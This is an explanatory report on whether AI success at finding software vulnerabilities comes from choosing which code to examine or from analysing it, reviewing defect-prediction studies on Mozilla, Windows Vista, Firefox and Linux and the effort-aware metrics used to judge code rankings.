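# Choosing where to look and analysing code: what explains AI success at finding software vulnerabilities

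## What is the difference between choosing where to look and analysing code?

Vulnerability discovery is the search for defects in software that someone could use to break its security. People have done this for decades by reading code and by running programs on strange inputs. Language models, which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text and code, now do a good deal of it too. Debate over how they do it intensified on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic (2026) announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company thought could reshape cybersecurity. To find a vulnerability in a large program, a searcher has to choose which code to examine, because there is far too much to examine it all properly, and then see what is wrong with it. Either skill could explain the success of a frontier model (one of the most capable models of its time).

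### Vulnerabilities, CVEs and codebases

A bug is any defect that makes a program misbehave. A vulnerability is a bug that someone can use to compromise the program's security. The CVE Program's *Terminology* describes the harm as affecting "confidentiality, integrity, or availability", meaning that an attacker reads data, alters it, or takes the service down. In a classic example, a program reads a message's length from the message itself, then copies that many bytes into a fixed-size space in memory without checking that they fit. This can work for years while the stated lengths are correct, but a sender who states a false length can overwrite the memory next to that space and sometimes take over the machine.

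The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program keeps a public catalogue of vulnerabilities, each with an identifier and a record describing it. People commonly use "a CVE" to mean one catalogued vulnerability, although the programme's glossary lists the term on its own as ambiguous. The catalogue is growing fast. Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, reported that one count of the CVEs published in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November and that another stood at 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025.

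These totals are a poor measure of how many dangerous defects people find. Epoch AI (2026), a research organisation that tracks them, warns that reporting practices vary a lot. For example, the Linux project gained the power to assign its own CVEs in February 2024 and then began assigning them for thousands of bug fixes. Even with consistent reporting, nobody would know what share of a program's vulnerabilities a search had found, because a vulnerability gets a CVE only after somebody finds it.

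A codebase is all of a project's source code, divided into files and, within files, into functions, which are named blocks that each do one job. The kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, has more than 43 million lines, according to Linux Pro Magazine's *More than 43 Million Lines of Code in Linux Kernel 7.2* (2026). A reviewer who read ten lines a minute, a brisk pace for this kind of reading, for eight hours a day and 250 days a year would need about 36 years to read it once. Each new version also adds 400,000 lines on average, according to Leemhuis in *Linux breaks through the 40 million line mark*. Reading those alone would take the reviewer about 83 working days, but a new version comes out every nine or ten weeks, which is at most 50 working days.

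A team can split the reading, but qualified experts are scarce, which is the starting point of Votipka's 2020 dissertation, *A Human-Centric Approach to Software Vulnerability Discovery*. A language model reads much faster than they do, but careful analysis by a model takes long reasoning and often requires building and running the program, which costs money. Every search therefore has an inspection budget, a limit on the code inspected, the money spent or the model output generated. Within that budget, some code will be examined closely and the rest briefly or not at all.

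### The stages of a search

The searcher first chooses which code to examine, then has to recognise a defect in it, which is easy to miss even when reading the right lines. The result is a candidate finding, a vulnerability report that nobody has confirmed. Confirming it means showing that the defect is real and that an attacker could reach it, usually by constructing an input that triggers it. The last step is to assess severity, which is how much damage the defect allows and to whom.

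Human experts also work in stages. Votipka and colleagues interviewed 25 of them for *Hackers vs. Testers* (2018). Some were testers, who check software before its release, and the others were hackers, who look for vulnerabilities afterwards. Both groups described much the same process. They gather information about the program, work out how it is built, map its attack surface (the places where an outsider can feed it input), explore those places by hand or with tools, recognise vulnerabilities, and report them. The two groups still got different results, which Votipka and colleagues attributed largely to experience and the security knowledge that comes with it. The interviews are good evidence of how experts think about their work, but they don't measure how many bugs each step helps to find.

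Experts find it hard to explain how they choose where to look. The security testers whom Happe and Cito interviewed for *Understanding Hackers' Work* (2023) said they were guided by intuition, which they traced to earlier jobs, hacking competitions and their own years as developers. They had a mental picture of how the software ought to behave and looked for operations that might make it do something else. Analysis also affects the choice of where to look next, because finding one vulnerability in an area draws more attention to it, which often leads to several more finds.

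In *The Industrial Age of Hacking*, Nosco, Marrero and colleagues added an explicit first step to Votipka's process, "targeting", in which a team leader picks the software to work on. They then tested how much targeting matters. Twelve people from US Cyber Command formed two balanced teams, and each team spent four working days on one strategy before swapping to the other for four more. The software all came from an old release of OpenWrt, an operating system for routers. Under the depth-first strategy, a team worked on only two programs, both network services and therefore obvious choices for an attacker. Under the breadth-first strategy, it could pick from about 1,000 others, and the leader told people to give up quickly when a program proved difficult. The main tool was fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of altered inputs and watching for crashes. Someone first has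 to write a harness, the code that delivers the inputs, for each program or part of one.

Nosco and colleagues ran every harness in three separate trials. The depth-first harnesses found 2 to 4 distinct bugs per trial, and the breadth-first harnesses found 23 to 49. The same people, using the same tools, found about eleven times as many bugs when they worked breadth-first.

Better choosing explains less of that increase than it appears to, because the teams also wrote about five times as many harnesses when they searched broadly (42 against 8 for one team, 61 against 12 for the other). Each harness found roughly twice as many bugs.

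So most of the gain seems to come from covering more programs, and a smaller part from bugs being easier to find in those programs. The comparison is also limited because software counted the bugs by grouping crashes, and many of those bugs may not be vulnerabilities. The difference passed the researchers' significance threshold only when they pooled both teams. They acknowledge that a thousand programs hold more bugs than two, but argue that this is why focusing too much on one target is a mistake. That is fair advice for a team that can look for bugs in any program, but it does little for someone who has to secure one of those two network services.

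### Two meanings of "triage"

Security people already use the word "triage" for a step that comes much later than choosing where to look. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the handling of vulnerabilities, lists "validation and triage" as a phase after discovery and reporting. An analyst checks that a report is accurate by trying to reproduce its main claims, then estimates the vulnerability's severity and ranks the report against others in the queue. Analysts often estimate severity with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which gives scores of up to 10. CERT/CC advises against hard cutoffs, such as ignoring everything below 7, because no scoring system is that precise.

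The growing number of CVEs has made this kind of sorting harder to sustain. The US standards institute NIST runs a database that adds severity scores and other details to CVE records. Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog* (2026) reports that NIST decided in April to do this only for the most critical entries, after submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025.

The rest of this report calls that activity "report triage" and uses "triage" alone to mean deciding which code to examine, and in what order, before anyone knows of a defect. "Analysis" means working out whether the selected code is vulnerable, and why. "Localization" means naming the file, function or lines where a vulnerability lies. A system can localize a vulnerability by triaging well, by analysing a lot of code well, or by doing both.

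### Putting the stages into a formula

Take the places in a codebase that hold a vulnerability, one each, and number them *i* = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The expected number of vulnerabilities that a search finds is

E[found] = Σᵢ P(examinedᵢ) × P(recognisedᵢ, given examinedᵢ) × P(confirmedᵢ, given recognisedᵢ)

For each place, the product is the chance that the search examines the code, recognises the defect and confirms it. The product is exact as long as nobody can confirm a defect without recognising it or recognise it without examining the code. The products can be added across places even when the places are not independent, because expectations add either way. Triage determines the chance of examining the code, while analysis determines the chance of recognising the defect and much of the chance of confirming it.

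Because the factors multiply, doubling any one of them everywhere doubles the total, but a probability can't exceed 1. If a system already examines 80% of the vulnerable places, better triage can raise the total by at most 25%. If it examines only 5%, better triage could in principle raise the total to 20 times its current level.

The expected recall, the share of real vulnerabilities that the search finds, is the total divided by the number of vulnerable places. This formula doesn't include false alarms. The usual measure of false alarms is specificity, the share of sound code that a system correctly leaves unflagged. Specificity has to be very high for a system to be useful. If 10 functions out of 10,000 are vulnerable, a system with 99% specificity still raises about 100 false alarms, and somebody has to work through all of them to find at most 10 real vulnerabilities.

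Severity is also missing, so a trivial defect counts as much as a disastrous one. Nosco and colleagues include severity in their rule for picking targets, which defines predicted profit as the likelihood of success times the value of success, minus the time needed times the skill required.

In an example with invented numbers, a program has 100 vulnerable places, and two systems can each examine at most a fifth of the code.

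| | Vulnerable places examined | Recognised | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 60 | 15 (25%) | 12 (80%) |
| System B | 20 | 15 (75%) | 12 (80%) |

System A is good at choosing where to look. The fifth of the code it reads contains 60 of the 100 vulnerable places, but it confirms only 12 of them. System B chooses no better than chance, so its fifth contains 20 vulnerable places, but it analyses code well enough to confirm 12 of those. A ranking by bugs found would place the two systems equal.

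An experimenter can tell them apart by changing one factor and leaving the others alone. If the experimenter chooses the code at random, System A's finds drop from 12 to 4, while System B's stay at 12. The experimenter can instead tell the system the correct location, a condition called a localization oracle. If both systems get all 100 locations and the budget to examine them, System A's finds rise to 20 and System B's to 60. These calculations assume that the two skills are fully separate, which they may not be, since a searcher often decides what to examine more closely by starting to understand it.

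### What depends on the answer

If frontier models gain mainly from choosing where to look, simpler methods may reproduce much of the gain. One is defect prediction, which ranks code statistically by how likely it is to contain bugs. It has used features such as size, complexity and change history for decades, and it takes very little compute. Another is a scaffold, the program around a model that gives it tools, divides the work and filters the results. The scaffold could give the model one file after another. A weaker model, pointed at the right code, would then find much of what the strongest one finds.

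If the gain comes from better analysis of code, showing a weaker model where to look would not help much, because it would read the vulnerable function and miss the flaw. Access to the strongest model would then matter much more to both defenders and attackers.

The same goes for uplift, the improvement a model brings over what people could do without it. Its size depends on the baseline. A frontier model's result may look transformative compared with what a person could do without tools. The same result might or might not be a modest improvement over a small model in a good scaffold, depending on which factor the small model lacks.

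IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026) describes Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic first shared Mythos Preview, as a differential access programme that gave the model to a few major technology companies but not to the general public. Anthropic has since moved to three tiers of access, which security teams apply for. Such limits hold attackers back only to the extent that the restricted model has abilities they cannot get elsewhere.

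A lot of AI-assisted searching clearly happens outside the programme. Cornelißen reports that the security firm VulnCheck credited Anthropic with 442 CVEs by 9 November, about half a percent of the year's total, while Josh Bressers of the same firm attributed most of the year's surge to AI-assisted search. That comparison doesn't show which skill is scarce, because a count of CVEs gives minor and critical flaws the same weight, and the hardest finds may well be among Anthropic's 442.

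## What did defect prediction learn about where bugs are?

Defect prediction means ranking code by how likely it is to contain bugs. Most of the main studies date from 2005 to 2015, before language models could usefully analyse code. They are a good test of how much choosing where to look can achieve by itself, because a defect predictor does almost no analysis. It might rank a file first because forty people changed it last year, but it can't identify a flaw in the file.

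### How to build a defect predictor

The builder of a defect predictor first chooses a unit to rank, such as a file, a component or a binary. In C++, a component is usually a source file and the header file that declares its contents. A binary is a compiled program file, and binaries in Windows often contain more than a million lines of code.

The next step is to describe each unit with numbers, called features. *Evaluating Complexity, Code Churn, and Developer Activity Metrics as Indicators of Software Vulnerabilities* (Shin, Meneely and colleagues, 2011) used 28 features to describe every file in the Firefox web browser and in one version of the Linux kernel. Some measured complexity, such as the number of lines or separate paths through the code. Others measured churn, which is how often people had changed the file and how many lines they had changed. The rest measured how many developers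 had worked on the file and how closely they worked with one another. Many predictors also count a file's past bugs. Calculating these features doesn't require understanding the code. They are useful because complicated code is hard to check and every change can introduce a mistake.

Then the builder needs labels, a record of which units turned out to be buggy. *Predicting Vulnerable Software Components* (Neuhaus, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2007) automated this step for Mozilla, the project behind Firefox. Its tool, Vulture, collected Mozilla's security advisories and followed their links to bug reports. It then searched the project's change history for messages that mentioned those bug numbers, and marked the files that the changes had touched. It traced 280 of 302 bug reports this way. Every other component counted as "neutral", meaning only that nobody had reported a vulnerability there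 yet.

With features and labels in hand, the builder trains a model. A common choice is logistic regression, which Shin and colleagues used in this form:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₃x₃

Here *p* is the probability that a file is vulnerable and each *x* is one of its features. Training picks the values of *b* that best fit the labels, and a positive *b* means that the predicted risk rises with that feature. They kept only three features in each model because extra ones mostly repeated the same information. Fewer than 1.4% of the files were vulnerable, so a model that labelled every file safe would have been right more than 98.6% of the time but missed every vulnerable file. To prevent this, they randomly discarded neutral files until the training data held equal numbers of vulnerable and neutral files.

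Finally, the builder sorts the files by *p*, and a reviewer works down the list until the inspection budget runs out. To test the predictor, researchers withhold some labels during training. They usually report recall, counted here in files, and precision, the share of flagged files that are vulnerable.

### Most bugs are in a small share of the files

In 2005, Ostrand, Weyuker and Bell published one of the best-known results, a model that predicted how many faults (bugs) each file in two large industrial systems would have in the next release. It used the file's size, age, type, changes and earlier faults. According to Shin and colleagues, the 20% of files with the most predicted faults contained 83% of the actual faults.

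In *Do too many cooks spoil the broth*, the same team (Weyuker, Ostrand and Bell, 2008) adapted the model to a system without regular releases, where 20% of the files contained 75% of the faults. A version with its features fixed in advance also worked well on three more systems. The concentration of bugs in a minority of files is probably the finding in this literature that has held up best, though the degree of concentration varies. Shin and colleagues note that in one telecommunications product, the 20% of files that a predictor ranked highest accounted for 58% of the failures, and even a perfect ranking would have reached only 61%.

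These percentages are based on the number of files, but files vary widely in length. Ranking the longest files first catches many bugs but also gives the reviewer a lot of code to read, so later researchers also scored rankings by the amount of code inspected.

Known vulnerabilities are concentrated too. Neuhaus and colleagues found them in only 424 of Mozilla's 10,452 components, about 4%. Of those components, 292 had appeared in just one security advisory and 132 in two or more. They thought this refuted the security folklore that code with past vulnerabilities is likely to have more.

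Their follow-up figures suggest that the folklore is mostly right. Between January and July 2007, Mozilla changed 149 components in response to new advisories. Of these, 81 had needed a security fix before and 68 had not. The 81 were 19% of the 424 components with a known history of vulnerabilities, while the 68 were only about 0.7% of the roughly 10,000 without one. Components with a past vulnerability were therefore about 28 times as likely to need a fix. Neuhaus and colleagues were right, more narrowly, that a team checking only those components would have missed 68 of the 149, nearly half.

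### Predictors built for vulnerabilities

Vulture's predictor used each component's imports (the lines that bring in services from other files) and the functions it called, but not its size or change history. Of 14 Mozilla components that imported one header file, 13 had needed security fixes. Neuhaus and colleagues trained the predictor on a random two-thirds of the components, tested it on the rest, and repeated this 40 times.

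Microsoft's Windows Vista was a harder case, with only 66 published vulnerabilities in more than 40 million lines of code. In *Searching for a Needle in a Haystack*, Zimmermann, Nagappan and Williams (2010) tested how well the standard features predicted vulnerabilities in its binaries: churn, complexity, test coverage, dependencies and the structure of the teams that wrote the code. Separately, they adapted the Mozilla idea and predicted vulnerabilities from which other binaries each one relied on. The results can be compared with those for Mozilla, Firefox and Linux.

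| Study | Software and unit | Features | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuhaus and colleagues, 2007 | Mozilla, components | Function calls | 70% | about 45% |
| Zimmermann and colleagues, 2010 | Windows Vista, binaries | Standard features | up to 67% | about 20% at best |
| Zimmermann and colleagues, 2010 | Windows Vista, binaries | Names of dependencies | 60% | 40% |
| Shin and colleagues, 2011 | Firefox and Linux kernel, files | Complexity, churn and developers | under 5% | over 80% |

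The Vista predictor with standard features was usually right when it flagged a binary, but it missed four out of five vulnerable ones. The Firefox and Linux predictors found most of the vulnerable files, but with a much larger number of false alarms. Much of this difference probably comes from how readily each model flagged code, rather than how well it could distinguish vulnerable code from the rest. The Vista and Firefox models both used logistic regression and flagged anything with a probability of at least about one half. The Vista model learned from data in which vulnerable binaries were as rare as in reality, so few binaries reached that threshold. The Firefox model learned from equal numbers of vulnerable and neutral files, so many files reached it. Shin and colleagues point out that a higher threshold would have raised their precision and lowered their recall.

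At the chosen threshold, the result was hard to act on. In one Firefox release, the model flagged 2,640 of about 11,000 files (24%). Its precision was below 3%, so fewer than 80 of the flagged files were known to be vulnerable. At one file a day, an engineer working every day would need more than seven years to check them all. On average, 27 of the 28 features differed significantly between vulnerable and neutral files, but their ranges overlapped, so many neutral files looked risky.

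Errors matter less in a ranking than in a yes-or-no prediction, because a reviewer can examine only the top entries. When Zimmermann and colleagues sorted the Vista binaries by predicted risk, the top one was vulnerable in 63% to 84% of trials, depending on the features. Among the top ten, the vulnerable share was 42% to 62%. Neuhaus and colleagues ranked 3,484 Mozilla components using function calls, and the top 30 contained on average 82% as many vulnerabilities as the best possible choice of 30. Their own summary shortens this to 82% of all vulnerabilities, which omits the comparison with the best possible choice.

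Better evidence that Vulture's ranking worked came later. A project page at Saarland University, where most of the team worked, lists ten highly ranked components and reports that five of them later needed security fixes. Ten is a small sample, but unlike a test on old data, this was a forecast about vulnerabilities nobody had yet reported.

### Which features carried the information

Change history predicted which files were vulnerable better than complexity did. For Firefox, the models that used churn or developer activity had to flag files containing 49% to 65% of the code, which still saved 16% to 42% of the reading compared with picking files at random. The models that used only complexity flagged 74% to 85% of the code, saved at most 7%, and at worst did slightly worse than random choice. Shin and colleagues had set a target of finding at least 70% of the vulnerable files while flagging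 at most 25% of the files with no known vulnerabilities. On the Linux kernel, the complexity models missed this target in all 100 test runs, while a model using only the number of developers met it in more than half.

The Vista data showed the same pattern, but weakly. How often people had edited a binary had the strongest correlation with its number of vulnerabilities, at 0.29 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The correlation for total lines of code was 0.28, and the one for the number of engineers who had worked on a binary and since left the company was almost as strong. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that these engineers take knowledge of the code with them. They also cite a study of Linux in which files changed by nine or more developers were 16 times as likely to have a vulnerability as files changed by fewer. Researchers still study these features. *Process-based Indicators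 of Vulnerability Re-Introducing* (2025) starts from complexity, churn and developer activity as possible signs of vulnerable code.

The Mozilla and Vista studies both found that what the code does also matters. On Vista, using the names of dependencies instead of standard features raised recall from about 20% to 40% and slightly lowered precision. Zimmermann and colleagues think this is because dependencies show what a program does. Programs that connect to the internet share some dependencies, and they are also the ones that outsiders can attack. In Mozilla, the four components with the most advisories all dealt with scripts, small programs that web pages run inside the browser.

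Researchers next used the words of the code itself. *Predicting Vulnerable Software Components via Text Mining*, by Scandariato, Walden and colleagues, described each component by the terms in its source code and how often each appeared, and tested this approach on 20 Android applications. In 2014, *Predicting Vulnerable Components*, by Walden, Stuckman and Scandariato, compared text features with the usual metrics on 223 vulnerabilities in three web applications, Drupal, Moodle and phpMyAdmin. The text features gave higher recall in all three.

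The metrics still helped. *Combining Software Metrics and Text Features for Vulnerable File Prediction* describes a predictor that used both metrics and text on the same three applications. Its F1 score, which balances precision and recall, was on average 47% higher than the best earlier models'. Counting words is a crude way to read code, but it shows that a predictor can improve by taking in more of what a program does, and language models take in much more.

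Another approach was to record which code outsiders could reach, known as the attack surface. When a program crashes, it often leaves a stack trace, a list of the functions that were running at the time. *Approximating Attack Surfaces with Stack Traces* (Theisen, Herzig and colleagues, 2015) treated any code that appeared in a Windows 8 crash as part of the attack surface. This selected 48.4% of the binaries, which contained 94.6% of the known vulnerabilities. Half the binaries could therefore be discarded with little loss, but the remaining half was only about twice as rich in vulnerabilities as the whole. The method narrowed the search much further on Firefox, where *Automated Attack Surface Approximation* (Theisen, 2015) selected 8.4% of the files, which contained 72.1% of the known vulnerabilities.

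One reason for caution is that some of the Windows crashes came from Microsoft's own fuzzing, which is done partly to find vulnerabilities. If people found some of the known vulnerabilities through the same fuzzing, the crash records would partly reflect where Microsoft had already looked.

### Why vulnerabilities are harder to predict than other bugs

The Windows results got worse when researchers made predictions for files instead of whole binaries. In 2015 a team at Microsoft repeated the Vista approach on two releases of Windows. For binaries they got similar results, with precision of about 75% and recall of about 20%. The engineers they consulted wanted predictions for individual files, because inspecting a million lines of flagged code is impractical. For files, precision fell below 50% and recall stayed below 20%. Theisen and colleagues got lower recall on Windows 8, with 7% for binaries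 and 2% for files. Restricting the predictor to code that had appeared in crashes raised these only to 10% and 5%.

Vulnerabilities are hard to predict partly because they are rare. A predictor learns by comparing good and bad examples, and in Firefox only 13% of the files with reported faults also had a reported vulnerability. Vulnerabilities also depend on things that counts of lines or changes can't capture, such as whether an attacker can reach the code and what they would gain. People tend to report ordinary bugs, but Walden and colleagues point out that those who find a vulnerability often have reasons to keep it secret, since they can use or sell it.

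The labels that do exist arrive late. In the three web applications, the median vulnerability stayed in the code for 871 days before somebody fixed it, and one lasted 3,993 days, almost eleven years. These figures probably understate the delay, because they leave out vulnerabilities nobody had found by the time of the study. Until someone finds the flaw, a vulnerable file counts as safe in the training data.

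Even the published details of vulnerabilities are unreliable. Walden and colleagues traced vulnerabilities back through old versions by hand to see when each first appeared. phpMyAdmin's own advisories named the correct first affected version in only 14 of 68 cases. They were usually right about the last affected version, which is the one that matters to users, but anyone who trains a predictor on older versions also needs to know the first.

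Late labels also make predictors look better than they are. Suppose a researcher in 2010 trains and tests a predictor on the 2006 version of a program, using every vulnerability reported since. A file whose flaw was found in 2009 is labelled vulnerable in the training data, but a team in 2006 would have labelled it safe, so the predictor learns from information that its users could not have had.

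Jimenez and colleagues measured the size of this effect in 2019, on 1,898 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, OpenSSL and Wireshark. They scored predictions on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The average score for Linux was 0.77 when the predictors could learn from every label, and fell to 0.08 when they could learn only from vulnerabilities already known at the time. Scores for the other two programs also fell sharply. This is a serious problem for earlier studies that split their data at random, including those of Mozilla and Vista, because their precision and recall may describe how well a predictor can fill gaps in a finished record, which is easier than forecasting.

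Shin and colleagues had already used a fairer test, training on older Firefox releases and predicting the next. Performance dropped at two releases. At one of them, the number of vulnerable files had jumped after a period with few for the model to learn from. A random split would have hidden these drops. Newer systems face the same problem. Ullah, Khan and colleagues (2026) warn in *LLMs for Software Vulnerability Prediction and Prioritization*, a review of 23 recent studies, that random splits from a single period can't show how well a system will predict future vulnerabilities. The problem is worse for language models, because their training data may have included the answers.

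### Whether developers used the predictions

A bug predictor can be accurate without changing how developers work. In a study published in 2013, Lewis and colleagues deployed a bug predictor across Google. It marked files with a history of bugs so that developers would review changes to them more carefully. The researchers found no identifiable change in developers' behaviour.

Ranking may still be useful for finding vulnerabilities despite this result. Google's developers were reviewing one another's everyday changes, not hunting for security flaws, and a dedicated team with a fixed budget might have made better use of the same list. But the complaint behind the result applies to any ranking of this kind. Developers wanted to know why the tool had flagged a file and what they could do about it. Knowing that a file has had many bugs explains the flag only vaguely, and working out what to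 do about it requires analysing the code.

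## How is a ranking judged, and why is file size hard to beat?

Ranking files takes very little effort. Most of the work is reading the code at the top of the list, so a useful score has to weigh the bugs a reader finds against the amount of code they read. Most published scores leave out the amount of code read. Herbold (2018), in *Benchmarking cross-project defect prediction approaches with costs metrics*, compared 26 predictors trained on data from other projects and remarked that few papers on such predictors check whether they save money.

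### Why accuracy misleads

Accuracy is the share of files that a predictor labels correctly. When nearly all code is sound, a predictor can score close to 100% by calling every file sound, as the Firefox figures showed. Arisholm, Briand and Johannessen (2010) found in *A systematic and comprehensive investigation of methods to build and evaluate fault prediction models* that accuracy also misleads in less extreme cases. They studied a telecom company's Java system of about 148,000 lines, in which fewer than 2% of classes (a Java class usually fills one file) needed a bug fix in the next release. They built 112 models from eight modelling techniques and seven combinations of features, and scored each model in several ways.

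Features that recorded how the code's structure had changed since the previous release gave the highest accuracy, 91% on average. But models using them were the worst at telling faulty classes from sound ones, as measured by ROC area, which is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen faulty class a higher score than a randomly chosen sound one. These models averaged 0.65, and guessing gives 0.5.

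ROC area works well when bugs are rare, but it gives a class of 50 lines the same weight as a class of 5,000. Models built on structural features, such as the number of methods in a class, had a respectable ROC area of 0.70. When Arisholm and colleagues accounted for reading effort, assuming that the effort to check a class is roughly proportional to its length, these models lost nearly all their advantage over random order.

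### How to charge for reading

The simplest measure that includes cost is recall at 20% of lines. A reader starts at the top of the ranking and stops after reading a fifth of the code:

Recall at 20% = bugs in the code read so far / all known bugs

The 20% comes from the old finding that a fifth of the files holds most of the bugs. Fu and Menzies (2017), in *Revisiting Unsupervised Learning for Defect Prediction*, concede that there is nothing special about the number. It is generous for vulnerability work, since the imaginary reviewer of the first section would need about seven years to review a fifth of the Linux kernel.

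A cost-effectiveness curve avoids committing to one budget. Its horizontal axis is the share of lines read, and its vertical axis is the share of bugs found. Random order gives a straight diagonal on average, because reading a tenth of the code finds about a tenth of the bugs. The best possible order goes by bug density, meaning bugs per line, with the densest file first. Arisholm and colleagues turned the curve into a score:

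CE(p) = [A(ranking) − A(random)] / [A(best) − A(random)]

Here *A* is the area under each curve, from zero up to a chosen share *p* of the lines. A score of 1 is the best possible, 0 is no better than random order, and a negative score is worse than random.

Many later studies use P_opt, which compares the ranking with the worst possible order as well:

P_opt = 1 − [A(best) − A(ranking)] / [A(best) − A(worst)]

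The worst order is the best one reversed, and a random order has a P_opt of 0.5. Over the whole curve, P_opt and CE give the same information, since P_opt = (1 + CE) / 2.

An invented program of 10,000 lines and 20 bugs shows how much the order matters.

| File | Lines | Bugs | Bugs per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4,000 | 6 | 1.5 |
| B | 2,400 | 4 | 1.7 |
| C | 1,600 | 5 | 3.1 |
| D | 900 | 2 | 2.2 |
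| E | 700 | 1 | 1.4 |
| F | 400 | 2 | 5.0 |

The reader can read at most 2,000 lines and recognises every bug in them. Bugs are spread evenly within each file, so half of file A contains three bugs.

| Order | Code read | Bugs found | Recall at 20% | P_opt, whole curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest first | half of A | 3 | 15% | 0.11 |
| Random, on average | a fifth of everything | 4 | 20% | 0.50 |
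| Smallest first | F, E and D | 5 | 25% | 0.89 |
| Densest first | F and C | 7 | 35% | 1.00 |

Nobody can rank by true density, because that requires knowing where the bugs are. Smallest-first needs only a line count, and it gets a P_opt of 0.89. That score makes it look better than it is, because P_opt measures the whole curve, including code beyond the reader's budget. Within that budget, smallest-first finds five bugs, while the best order finds seven.

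### When largest-first and smallest-first win

If the same reader had a budget of two files, whatever their length, largest-first would find ten bugs in A and B, but the reader would have to go through 6,400 lines. Smallest-first would find three bugs in F and E, in 1,100 lines. Largest-first therefore does well whenever a study counts files rather than lines, and it also tends to do well on ROC area and ordinary recall.

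Smallest-first wins on lines if bugs increase more slowly than length. Fu and Menzies quote a very early formula for this, which Fumio Akiyama published in 1971:

bugs = 4.86 + 0.018 × lines

By this formula, a file of 100 lines has about 6.7 bugs and a file of 1,000 lines has about 22.9, so the shorter file has nearly three times as many bugs per line. The constants come from 1971 software, but shorter files have more bugs per line in any program where a file ten times as long has fewer than ten times the bugs. If bugs increased faster than length, ranking the largest files first would also find more bugs per line.

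The advantage of smallest-first also depends on reading effort being proportional to length. Opening an unfamiliar file takes some effort however short it is, since the reader has to learn what the file is for and what calls it. If this takes as much effort as reading 300 lines, smallest-first finds only three bugs within the budget in the example, and largest-first finds about two and a half. The gap in recall shrinks from ten percentage points to about two.

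Both measures also omit the cost of missed bugs. Herbold's *On the costs and profit of software defect prediction* (2019) distinguishes cost metrics, which cover part of the expense, from cost models, which try to calculate all of it. P_opt and CE are cost metrics, so a good score suggests that a ranking is worth using but doesn't show that it saves more than it costs.

### Trained models against a line count

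In the telecom system, the choice of modelling technique made little difference once Arisholm and colleagues accounted for the amount of code to be read, but the choice of features mattered a lot. When 20% of the code was read, models using structural features scored a CE of 0.007, less than 1% of the best possible gain over random order, and about half of them did worse than random. Models using process features, which covered past changes, past bugs and the developers involved, scored 0.285. A reader following these models' rankings found about 60% of the faults on average.

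Adding the structural features to the process features lowered the score from 0.285 to 0.129, probably because structural features mostly track length and so push long classes up the list. Shin and colleagues' results for Firefox fit this explanation, since their complexity models saved little or no reading.

The figure of 60% may mislead vulnerability hunters who can inspect only a little code. At 1% of the code, the process models' average CE was 0.19, with a standard deviation of 0.21 across models and test sets. A ranking that is dependable over a fifth of a program can therefore still be unreliable over the first 1%.

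A predictor can account for the effort of reviewing code from the start, as Mende and Koschke (2010) proposed in *Effort-Aware Defect Prediction Models*. In *Revisiting common bug prediction findings using effort-aware models*, Kamei, Matsumoto and colleagues (2010) considered it more realistic to include that effort when evaluating predictions. Kamei later led the work on EALR, a linear regression trained to predict bugs divided by inspection effort. It ranks individual code changes as developers make them. With 20% of the effort needed to inspect every change, it found 35% of the changes that introduced bugs.

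Also in 2010, Menzies and colleagues described ManualUp, which ranks modules smallest first. They also tuned a rule-learning program to the task, and it did better than standard learning methods. ManualUp caused the field more trouble, because it needs no training data and is very hard to beat.

Yang and colleagues (2016), in *Effort-aware just-in-time defect prediction*, applied the idea to changes. They built 12 rankings, each sorting the changes by a different measurement, with the smallest value first. They left out the numbers of lines added and deleted, which make up the inspection effort. These rankings are "unsupervised", meaning they don't learn from labelled examples of buggy and clean changes. The paper reported that many of them beat the best supervised predictors, including EALR. One of the two best rankings used the length of the file before the change.

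This result was embarrassing for a field that had spent decades on trained models, and Fu and Menzies checked it. They reran the published code on the same six open-source projects and got almost exactly the same figures. They trained each model on two months of changes and tested it on two months of later changes. They also added a predictor, OneWay, which uses the training data only to pick one of the 12 simple rankings.

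| Project | EALR | Shortest file first | OneWay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugzilla | 30% | 45% | 36% |
| Eclipse Platform | 30% | 43% | 41% |
| Mozilla | 18% | 36% | 33% |
| Eclipse JDT | 34% | 45% | 42% |
| Columba | 42% | 44% | 56% |
| PostgreSQL | 36% | 43% | 44% |
| Average | 32% | 43% | 42% |

The figures are median recall at 20% of the effort. On P_opt, EALR averaged 0.58, shortest-file-first 0.71 and OneWay 0.69.

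Fu and Menzies nevertheless say that they refute Yang and colleagues. They object that averages over six projects hide many failures. Within most projects, about half of the 12 simple rankings had significantly lower recall than the best trained model, and without labels nobody could tell in advance which ones to trust. This is a good argument against choosing a simple ranking arbitrarily, but a much weaker one against file length, which beat EALR in all six projects. OneWay is also barely a trained model, since its output is one of the simple rankings, and it did clearly better than file length on only one project.

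Their stronger point is about precision, which here means the share of inspected changes that introduced bugs. Random forests, a standard learning method that combines many decision trees, averaged 46%, while OneWay averaged 19%. In five of the six projects, OneWay's precision was slightly below the share of all changes that introduced bugs. On Mozilla, for example, its precision was 4%, while 5% of all changes introduced bugs.

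So the changes at the top of these rankings were no riskier than average, but they were short enough for the reader to inspect a great many of them. Based on the recall, the precision and the overall share of bad changes, OneWay's reader appears to have inspected roughly half of all changes while reading a fifth of the changed lines. Guo, Shepperd and Li (2018) found the reason in the same kind of data, where the sizes of changes are extremely skewed and, in their words, "effort distributions dominate effort-aware models". A ranking can therefore score well without any information about bugs, by avoiding a few enormous changes.

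The same problem turned up in predictors trained on one project and used on another. *How Far We Have Progressed in the Journey* (Zhou et al., 2018) compared them with ManualUp and with ManualDown, which puts the largest modules first. The two size rankings matched or beat most of the published predictors, including many new ones. Zhou and colleagues concluded that the field may have made less real progress than researchers had thought. *Revisiting Heterogeneous Defect Prediction* (Chen et al., 2019) tested five newer methods, designed for cases where the two projects record different features. On two measures that ignore how much code must be read, the new methods were not significantly better than some of the simple ones, particularly those of Zhou and colleagues.

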